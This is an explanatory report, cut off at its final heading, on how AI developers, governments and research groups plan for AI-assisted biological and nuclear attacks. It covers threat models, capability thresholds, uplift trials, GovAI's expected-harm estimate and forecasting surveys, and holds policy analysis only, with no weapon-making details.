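# Planning for AI-assisted attacks with nuclear and biological weapons

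## What the planning is for and who does it

AI companies, governments and research institutes try to work out in advance whether an AI model could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack with a biological or nuclear weapon, and what to do if it could. They write scenarios, estimate probabilities and damage, test models, run experiments with volunteers and rehearse crises with officials. This work leads to restrictions on models and, increasingly, to laws. Many of the documents use the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), the usual grouping of weapons of mass destruction. Most of the effort goes into biology, because a contagious agent can spread far beyond its first target.

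### Why planners cannot wait for the first attack

Planners have little historical precedent to draw on. Terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers the catastrophic risks from all of Anthropic's Claude models.

The case for preparing anyway rests on expected damage, which is the chance of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the harms. One estimate that Anthropic cites puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. If AI raised the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic on that scale by a tenth of a percentage point, a figure invented for illustration, expected damage would rise by $16 billion a year in the United States alone. Nobody knows the real figure, which is much of what makes the planning difficult.

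Anthropic aims to prevent catastrophes rather than learn from small failures, as aviation did. It argues that rare catastrophes offer few early warnings that a company could respond to step by step, and that defences against a biological weapon are much harder to build than defences against a cyberattack. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company classes the scenarios as "low-probability/high-impact" and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

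Some people doubt that warnings will be scarce. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that someone who explores AI for a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, and that companies focused on pandemics will miss the warning. They offer no case of this happening, but acting on their argument would take little effort. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, wants governments to decide before a crisis which signs will trigger which actions.

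Trial and error also fails because it is too slow. In announcing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) says it supported an extensive laboratory trial that produced ambiguous results. Stronger models are released before such studies finish, so planners' best evidence tends to be about a model that people have stopped using.

### The terms planners use

Uplift is how much more likely or able a person is to succeed at a harmful task with an AI model than with the other means they have. A model can supply a great deal of information about virology without giving any uplift to someone who would have found the same information in a library. How large the uplift looks also depends on how it is measured. Suppose one novice in fifty would get through some stage of a project with a search engine, and one in ten with a model. The model raises the success rate at that stage fivefold,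 or by eight percentage points, but it leads to no additional attacks if everyone fails at a later stage.

A threat model is a written account of who might cause a harm, by what broad route, with what help from AI, and how bad it would be. Anthropic's threat models also include the company's reasons for prioritizing each one. Chinese researchers use a similar scheme from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates what a model can do from who might misuse it and under what conditions. This helps planners distinguish a capable model that no one is likely to misuse from a mediocre one that a dangerous person could use.

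A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds out in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, bases thresholds on ability because developers can measure it more easily than the probability of a disaster, and because it tracks danger better than the amount of computing power used in training. Anthropic has two thresholds in this field. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

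Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Blocking everything an attacker might want would also block vaccine researchers. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff when it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill learned by doing, which written instructions do not fully convey, such as how a reaction looks when it is ready or an unwritten step that everyone in a laboratory knows. If tacit knowledge is a high barrier, a chatbot that supplies text changes little. Experts disagree about how high the barrier is, and this underlies many disagreements about AI and biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments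 rely too heavily on this barrier and so create a false sense of security.

### Novices, expert-backed groups and states

Planners sort possible attackers into three kinds, because the same model could transform one project and add nothing to another.

Novices are individuals or small groups with little money and at most basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. They would use AI in place of the expert they do not have. In its 2025 review of member companies' policies, the Frontier Model Forum found that the companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors.

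Expert-backed groups already have trained scientists and moderate resources, so they do not need AI to tutor them. Anthropic compares the help AI might give them to that of a team of world-class specialists who suggest hypotheses and improve designs. Estimates of what such a group looks like vary a lot. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, for example, describes "moderately capable groups" with hundreds of researchers, far more than a few rogue biologists.

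States have experts, facilities and the means to keep both secret, so AI mostly helps them work faster. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which lists several states as likely to maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes. The difference between a state and an expert-backed group is not always clear. In 2025 Anthropic's higher threshold referred to moderately resourced state programmes, while its 2026 version gives expert-backed teams as the example. The distinction still matters in practice because Anthropic's main protections against misuse and theft of its models explicitly exclude state programmes that target the company.

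Hersman and Nelson think the field pays too much attention to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist organisations. Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that significant dual-use research efforts "are associated with state actors of concern". Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks, and said that intent is hard to establish. Five cases caught by one company are also weak evidence of how many novices are trying, but they do make it hard to defend planning only for attacks by amateurs.

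### How the barriers differ for biological and nuclear weapons

Knowledge and skill are the main barrier to biological weapons, and a language model might supply both. Cheaper, more standardized laboratory supplies have already lowered some of the material barriers. Planners therefore study what information a model can provide, how well it troubleshoots, and how much it helps the person using it.

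Nuclear weapons need special material, which is kept in guarded facilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that experts considered access to high-quality nuclear material the main obstacle for an attacker, and hazardous knowledge a lesser concern. They concentrated on theft of material and sabotage of civilian facilities, and suggested that testing a site's physical and computer security may achieve more than testing AI models. Because nuclear material is hard to get, Anthropic left nuclear weapons out of the main analysis in its first Risk Report, though it was working with the US Department of Energy to model the risk.

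Nuclear risks are even harder to test for because much of the information a company would need to write a realistic test is sensitive or classified. A biologist can often judge a model's answer from published science, but the company's staff may not be legally allowed to see the correct answer to a nuclear question.

### Who does the planning

No single organisation has everything this planning requires. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to recognise a new capability, but people who understand weapons and conflict are needed to judge when it creates a concrete danger.

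AI developers have the most information about their models and how people use them. They produce safety frameworks, test results for each new model and, in Anthropic's case, periodic risk reports and accounts of misuse. They also decide whether to release each model, and they have a commercial stake in that decision.

Governments know more than AI companies about weapons and the people who want them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, can use classified expertise to assess models. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release, and Anthropic credits both with useful insights. In the US, companies take part voluntarily. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*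 (2026), the UK institute's tests found that models have improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

Outside government, the research organisation RAND publishes risk analyses and policy proposals. Lee (2026), in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out which policies should follow if a tool acquires particular dangerous capabilities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on both biological and nuclear dangers, runs crisis exercises and advocates joint rules, as in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. NTI also studies relations between states, and its *Trump-Xi Summit* argues that perceptions of AI-aided bioweapons may contribute more to the danger than actual capability does, which tests of models cannot confirm or rule out.

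The Frontier Model Forum lets competing companies exchange information. Its publications cover types of biological test, ways of reporting results, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* sets out its policy that experts review the material before release, since a careless paper on the subject could help an attacker. As a result, outsiders see less of the reasoning than they might like.

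### From the first frameworks to the risk reports

The whole enterprise is about three years old.

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, built on if-then commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, then stricter safeguards apply. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
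- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, because it can no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging industry consensus on the same "non-expert" threshold.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy, having found preset thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and issues its first Risk Report.
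- April 2026: More than 100 experts meet at Asilomar in California. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, publish principles drawn from the discussion.
- June 2026: Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but calls this much less clear than for earlier models.
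- August 2026: Anthropic issues a further Risk Report. In assessing an unreleased model it is less confident than before, since its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Over the same period, California, New York and the European Union began turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties. These duties leave developers a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats that make it hard to compare companies' biological risk evaluations.

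### From scenario to defence

Planners first choose a scenario and estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. They then measure what AI adds by testing the model's knowledge, asking specialists to probe it at length (expert red-teaming), and running uplift trials, which compare people who do a task with a model to people who do it without one. Someone must then decide from this evidence whether the model has crossed the threshold.

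The choice of defences depends on the verdict. A developer may add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that label conversations as dangerous or harmless and can block the dangerous ones. It may also give vetted users a less restricted version of its model, which is called trusted access. Governments can prepare hospitals, supplies and laws. Officials and experts test their plans in tabletop exercises, where they respond step by step to a fictional crisis.

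Anthropic's first Risk Report judged the risks from known and novel weapons on different grounds. For known weapons, Anthropic could not say whether its strongest models had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards and called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". That judgment depends on the safeguards working. For novel weapons, it called the risk low, with substantial uncertainty, because the models were not yet good enough to help much. The only mitigation it listed for novel weapons was to keep monitoring the models' capabilities. This argument weakens as models improve, and four months later Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

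## Which scenarios are singled out

Both judgments start from a scenario. Anthropic could have chosen many others, such as an accident in a legitimate laboratory, a chemical attack on a city, a state reviving an old weapons programme, or sabotage at a nuclear plant. The company prefers to study a few risks closely, partly because it expects some of the safeguards it develops for them to work against other risks. Its February 2026 Risk Report covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and the automation of research.

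### What puts a scenario on the list

Anthropic sets out its criteria in an appendix. A scenario should combine large potential harm with a high enough likelihood. Sometimes the company makes a rough numerical estimate of expected damage, and sometimes its staff reason informally.

AI must also be a clear cause of danger beyond what other technology and the state of the world already create. This is hard to judge because it depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. If a group uses a chatbot to finish a project that it would have finished three months later anyway, it is unclear how much of the damage to attribute to the chatbot. Anthropic has no general rule for this and says it depends on the case.

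Anthropic also gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or have done little damage in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that. Biological terrorism has been rare and has done little damage, so the case for including it depends on how good those reasons are.

Anthropic's 2025 article on biological risk gave two reasons for concern about AI-assisted attacks. First, the internet is full of contradictory information and cannot help someone whose unfamiliar procedure has just gone wrong, whereas a capable model might. Second, terrorist groups have been quick to adopt encrypted messaging, cryptocurrency and social media, so they would probably try AI too. Most of the testing addresses the separate question of whether AI would get them past the obstacles that stopped earlier groups.

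Biology ranks even higher because of weak defences and a lack of warning, which are both part of Anthropic's case for prevention. Cyberattacks are not on the list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds it odd that they are still missing.

The criteria are not weighted, so someone could accept all of them and still choose different scenarios. Mowshowitz worries more broadly that planners who pick out a few threat models will end up thinking only about those.

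### Novices with known weapons

Individuals and small groups with modest means sometimes attempt mass murder, for various reasons. Anthropic worries that they could kill far more people with a chemical or biological weapon, and that a sufficiently capable model could raise a novice to the level of an expert. The scenario covers only chemical and biological agents that already exist. Anthropic developed it with the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and experts at a Frontier Model Forum workshop.

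Covid-19 caused an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, and the International Monetary Fund projected $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. By some estimates, the 1918 flu killed 2% of the world's population. These figures show how bad a pandemic can get, but not how often a novice's attack would start one. Without that probability, Anthropic relies on expected damage, which is high even if the risk rises only modestly.

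In this scenario, Anthropic expects a novice's project to take months, with the novice coming back to the AI for guidance dozens of times. It therefore worries most about safeguard failures that would allow sustained help, and less about brief lapses. The company concedes that it could be wrong and that someone might get a useful plan from a single session. Mowshowitz thinks one session could well be enough, because an attacker may be stuck on only one problem that a good answer would solve.

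### Expert-backed teams with novel weapons

In the other scenario, a group with trained scientists and moderate resources develops a weapon worse than anything seen so far, including natural pandemics. According to Mowshowitz, by August 2026 Anthropic was anticipating potential damage at least ten times that of Covid-19, though it considered human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible.

This scenario requires a well-resourced attempt to develop the weapon in violation of international agreements. The attempt would have to succeed, and someone would then have to release the weapon, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. The report includes the scenario because it could do more damage than any scenario the report leaves out.

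Mowshowitz distrusts arguments that multiply the probabilities of unlikely steps, and this one has only three steps. Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, so the attempt may already be under way, and accidental releases have happened before. That is a fair objection to calling the sequence highly unlikely, but it also strengthens the case for planning and so supports keeping the scenario on the list.

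A bigger problem is that nobody knows quite what to test. In February Anthropic had not yet worked out which kinds of AI help would matter most to such a team. Planners can study how people made existing weapons, but they have no such record for new ones. Anthropic later reworded its CB-2 threshold to focus on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. This gives testers something more definite to look for, though Mowshowitz worries that it ignores other ways AI could help.

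### What the two scenarios leave out

Two kinds of attacker and two kinds of weapon make four combinations, and Anthropic plans for only two of them.

Anthropic leaves out novices with novel weapons because it judged that its models could not help them enough. It says it will add this combination if models advance enough to make it plausible.

Well-resourced groups with known weapons fail a different criterion. They could probably succeed without AI, so AI would hardly be the cause. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this. He argues that making a hard project much easier still matters, and that a "well-resourced" group is almost by definition one that could succeed anyway. He has a point, because the groups that could succeed without AI include some that would do so next month and others that would probably give up after five years, and AI could matter a great deal to the latter.

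Chemical weapons fall within both scenarios but get less attention, although they have done terrible damage in the past. Chemical agents do not spread from person to person, so Anthropic expects that attackers would need many separate attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to detect them. For now the company prioritizes biological agents with pandemic potential and keeps chemical threats under review.

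### Which weapons the frameworks cover

Anthropic reviewed the published safety frameworks of frontier AI developers in July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk. Developers agree less about other weapons.

OpenAI's initial beta framework tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as a single category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed that category to biological and chemical capabilities and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, research categories could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking.

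OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It brings back the four-part CBRN label, but the capability tiers under it mention only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI puts biological tests first because the potential harm is greater. For nuclear weapons, it cites the familiar obstacles of classified information and scarce material.

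Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps all four weapon types in one formal domain. In April 2026 the company added a "tracked" level below its existing "critical" level to catch significant risks that appear earlier. Anthropic previously planned for all four types but now concentrates on chemical and biological weapons.

In the table, "tracked" means that the developer has a formal capability threshold or tier for the weapon type.

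| Developer and document | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Studied | Studied |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tracked, first in line for tests | Tracked | Studied, under the CBRN label | Studied, under the CBRN label |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
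| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 | Tracked, pandemic agents first | Tracked, lower priority | Left out, but studied with the Department of Energy | Left out |

Google DeepMind looks like the most thorough of the three, but its shared heading for four weapon types doesn't show how much testing each one gets. Anthropic also prohibits its models from helping with the weapons it leaves out, since its usage policy covers all four. In practice, tracked weapons differ from the others because a worrying test result for one obliges the developer to respond under its own rules.

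The companies also set very different thresholds for harm. OpenAI applies the Governance Framework to any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. One chemical attack could exceed that threshold and still do far less harm than Covid-19. Anthropic therefore ranks chemical weapons low partly because of how it defines a catastrophe.

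### Agents that operate biological tools

Both of Anthropic's scenarios are easiest to picture with a person typing questions into a chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) covers a newer arrangement, in which an AI agent (a model that can plan and carry out tasks using other software) operates specialised AI tools that scientists use for biological design and analysis. Using these tools normally requires training in both biology and computing.

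Experts whom the Forum consulted saw two dangers in AI agents. Agents could lower the barrier to entry for untrained people by choosing tools, running them and interpreting the results. They could also increase the maximum harm by helping sophisticated groups with designs that would otherwise be impractical. Agents thus mainly add a new route into the novice and expert scenarios, rather than a new scenario.

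The Forum also describes a less familiar scenario, in which agents do much of the work with little human involvement and people find it harder to notice or interrupt. OpenAI already covers this scenario in its highest CBRN tier, which a model reaches if, once connected to equipment, it can complete the full cycle of producing a biological threat without human intervention.

The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 RAND assessment, which found that agents can already do initial tool-selection and tool-operation tasks. This is still far short of guiding a novice through a whole project. The Forum expects agents to coordinate longer projects "in the near future" but calls its concerns preliminary.

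The scenario is worth planning for now because a company that tests only its chatbot could miss the danger. The Forum warns that a model and a tool together may have abilities that neither has alone. It also expects the warning signs to be scattered across tool calls, code and data access, where a monitor built for conversations might miss them.

Model developers control only part of this arrangement, since other people make the tools. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) summarizes figures on these tools from the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with contributions from 100 experts. According to the summary, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Only 3% of the 375 tools in one survey have any safeguards.

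### How other assessments rank the dangers

No one outside the companies really ranks these dangers in the same order. The nearest thing to a ranking is a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, taken together, ranked among the top five. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the researchers put the chance of such a catastrophe at 21% over five years if companies stay on their current course. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that their estimate falls to 12% by 2030 with efforts to reduce the risk.

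These numbers are alarming, but they don't support putting biology first, because the category includes chemical and biological weapons, nuclear explosives and cyberattacks. The researchers also counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, even if nobody died.

The International AI Safety Report describes the risks of general-purpose AI without ranking these scenarios, and treats biological and chemical risks together. Its evidence is relevant to both of Anthropic's scenarios. The summary *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* highlights that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with heightened safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It also covers AI "co-scientists" that support top researchers, which would matter more to an expert team than to novices, though the summary's author remains sceptical about them.

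The US intelligence community's Annual Threat Assessment for 2026 focuses more on states, at least in the parts that Anthropic relies on. Besides listing the likely weapons programmes, the agencies warn that advances such as synthetic biology and genomic editing "could lead to novel biological threats". This supports planning for sophisticated attackers, but it does not rank biological weapons against nuclear ones and provides little evidence about novices.

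### Lone actors or state programmes

Hersman and Nelson's objection to the field's focus on lone terrorists is really a complaint about how planners choose scenarios.

The argument for putting lone actors first is that AI could change the most for them, since a novice has no experts to ask and a state already employs scientists. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. These figures depend entirely on the assumed effects of AI, and experts disagree about how seriously to take lone attackers.

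Brent and McKelvey's case study is of a real person, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case is decent evidence that a determined individual can master difficult practical work, but weaker evidence about biology, where the work is different.

Companies also have more power over novices than over states. A novice has to get help from a company's product, and the company can refuse to give it, while a state may be able to steal a model or build its own.

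The case for putting states first is that they need much less help from AI before the result is dangerous. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 and the misuse cases the company disclosed in September lend this some support. However, a state may never use a weapon it develops, and might have developed it without AI.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to consider only attacks that AI makes possible for the first time, or also weapons projects that it makes faster and cheaper. Planners who consider only new possibilities will concentrate on novices. Including faster and cheaper projects means taking states seriously too, and current models clearly do speed up research.

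Some of the attention has already shifted to experts because of what current models can do. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic treats several models as having crossed the novice threshold, so its latest assessment focuses on whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate their work. Novices remain a concern and the safeguards against them stay in place, but another test showing that a model helps novices would not change much at this point.

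That still leaves states only partly covered. Companies are well placed to plan for individuals and small teams, who have to use the companies' products. Planning for state programmes depends on intelligence that companies mostly do not have, so governments will have to do most of that planning.

Both sides assume that somebody means harm. But the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that policymakers have historically underrated the risks from the routine work of well-intentioned scientists, even as high-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents have multiplied (CNAS, 2024). OpenAI includes accidents in its definition of CBRN risk, but its capability tiers are about people creating threats, and none of them covers a careful scientist who makes a mistake with an AI model's help.

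## How a scenario becomes a risk estimate

Choosing a scenario does not settle how much effort it deserves. To weigh one danger against another, or against the cost of a safeguard, planners need a rough idea of how much harm to expect in a year. The basic formula has three terms:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage if it does*

Suppose attackers make one attempt every ten years, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success kills a million people. Expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. But almost every year would have no deaths, and about one year in a thousand would have a million.

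### Where AI enters the formula

AI could raise all three terms. The number of attempts could rise because more people would be able to make one, and because people who would never start a hopeless project might start one that looks feasible. Attempts could succeed more often because attackers have better help. The damage could be greater if AI helps a skilled team produce something worse than any known agent. Since the terms multiply, doubling each makes expected harm eight times as large.

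Some analysts use words instead of numbers in the formula. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parameters and grades how likely AI is to affect each. For AI-assisted planning, the grade is "likely or probable" for two parameters and "realistic possibility" for the third. The paper concludes that expected harm will rise meaningfully if these grades are right. Verbal grades avoid false precision, but readers cannot multiply them to find out whether expected harm would double or grow fiftyfold.

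### A worked example

GovAI's estimate for lone attackers, by Luca Righetti, uses numbers instead. AI companies kept publishing their models' scores on biology tests, but it was unclear what the scores implied about the chance of an attack.

He began with one narrow scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, sets off an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He then decided in advance which test results would count as a warning. The main one is a hypothetical trial result, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of science graduates able to make influenza virus. He estimated the risk without AI, estimated it again after changing the inputs that such a result would affect, and compared the two totals.

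Righetti estimates that, without AI, about 89,000 people in the world could make a known virus. Very few of them would want to, so he puts the chance of an attack at about 1% a year. He gives an attack a one-in-five chance of causing an epidemic and assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

| | Without AI | With AI, before safeguards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11-fold |
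| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7-fold |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | none |
| Expected deaths a year, by plain multiplication | 3,750 | 26,250 | 7-fold |
| Expected deaths a year, as GovAI published them | 2,000 | 14,000 | 7-fold |

The second row covers the first two terms of the formula, attempts and success, and the third covers damage. On the published figures, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, a figure the US government uses in cost-benefit analysis, for a total of $105 billion a year. He rounds this to $100 billion. The estimate leaves out illness and economic disruption.

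Multiplying single numbers overshoots the published totals because Righetti gave each input a range, ran 100,000 simulations that drew values from those ranges, and reported the median result. The results are heavily skewed toward high values, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year before AI's effect is included. This puts the average well above the median, and expected harm is an average. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, as this kind of data often does, the average is about four times the published figure. GovAI's headline numbers are therefore probably too low as estimates of expected harm, even if every input is right.

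The number of capable people rises more than the risk does because the people most likely to attack gain less from AI than others do. Righetti assumes that trained laboratory biologists are ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an attack, partly because they know the option exists. AI only doubles the share of biologists who could succeed. Most of the newly capable people come from much larger groups that are less interested in attacking.

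Righetti also considered a case in which AI helps attackers find a more dangerous pathogen. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but the average death toll quadruples to 10 million. Expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. Almost all of the extra harm comes from the damage term, and tests of whether novices can follow instructions would not measure it.

The inputs also interact. If AI raised graduates' success rate to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If the share of graduates willing to try rose to one in a million and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. If both happened, expected deaths would exceed 100,000. It seems quite plausible that both would happen together, since people are more likely to attempt something that works.

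### What history can and cannot supply

Probabilities are hard to estimate from past attacks because there have been so few. Terrorists have never successfully used a contagious pathogen. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. In the 1970s the Rhodesian government's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, failed several times with biological agents, and then turned to a nerve agent, which killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995.

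Past attempts are usually taken to show that these weapons are hard to make and that the difficulty deters most people from trying. If so, the historical rate of attempts is a poor guide to how often people would try if AI removed some of the difficulty.

One database that GovAI used lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Of the 130 attempts to obtain biological agents, 26 succeeded, including 10 of the 48 made by individuals. Causing a catastrophe with an agent takes much more than obtaining it. The counts also overstate the success rate, since quietly abandoned plots may leave no trace.

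Public sources could have huge gaps. They list about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti they believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least thirty times the rate of recorded incidents.

Righetti had to estimate by analogy what share of people would try to cause an epidemic. He counted about two cases in thirty years of science graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could have, which gives one attempt per 100 million people per year. He also considered known attempts by Americans to assassinate a US president, which are about ten times as frequent relative to population. For science graduates he chose a rate in between, three per 100 million. To judge how long an attacker would keep trying before giving up, he looked at earlier terrorist plots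 and, as a sanity check, at how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. There is no better data on how long lone attackers persist with viruses, and these sources gave roughly the same result, that about half of those still trying drop out each time the effort doubles.

Damage is easier to estimate, because there have been many natural epidemics. Most of the estimates Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Much of that average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such events, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters who reviewed the question thought human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people were much less likely than the history of natural epidemics implies. An attacker might choose the agent that is easiest to make rather than the deadliest,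 but an attack, unlike a natural epidemic, would be intended to cause harm.

### What forecasters expect

When planners lack data, they ask for estimates, preferably from people with relevant knowledge. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's inputs. Their middle estimates were somewhat lower than his, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning. They also disagreed with one another so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

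The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed a larger group, made up of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, without showing them Righetti's estimates. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under thirteen scenarios for what AI could do. The question is broader than Righetti's because it is not limited to lone attackers, but it requires ten times as many deaths.

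The median expert's initial estimate was a 0.3% chance. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza case, it fell to 0.4% if suppliers of synthetic DNA were required to screen customers and orders and models were protected against users tricking them into giving dangerous help.

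The experts gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus than to one in which a model has done well on a test, although the first should be much more dangerous. With so few respondents, the difference may be noise. Still, the similar estimates suggest that the experts had a general sense that capable AI makes the risk several times higher, and that the exact condition did not matter much to them.

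Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast then implied a yearly risk of around 1.5%.

A later survey found no such increase. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though a model had passed the virology test months earlier. The two surveys did not put the same question to all the same people, so the forecasters did not necessarily contradict themselves. But conditional forecasts are only useful to planners if people change their estimates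 when the condition comes true, and this result is some evidence that they don't.

The same forecasters also predicted the outcome of a laboratory trial with novices. They expected 27% of those with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did, about the same as without AI. Virologists were furthest off, with a median prediction of 40%. When Parry and colleagues asked again after the results came out, 65 of the 77 forecasters replied. Of those, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

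Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI's progress on tests by years and greatly overestimated what a novice could do with mid-2025 models. They now expect only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers could easily be too low, given how badly forecasters underestimated progress on tests.

If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI still made no large difference. A fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double the estimated risk, presumably because making something is only part of what an attacker has to do, and most people who could do it never would.

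### How far one guess can move the answer

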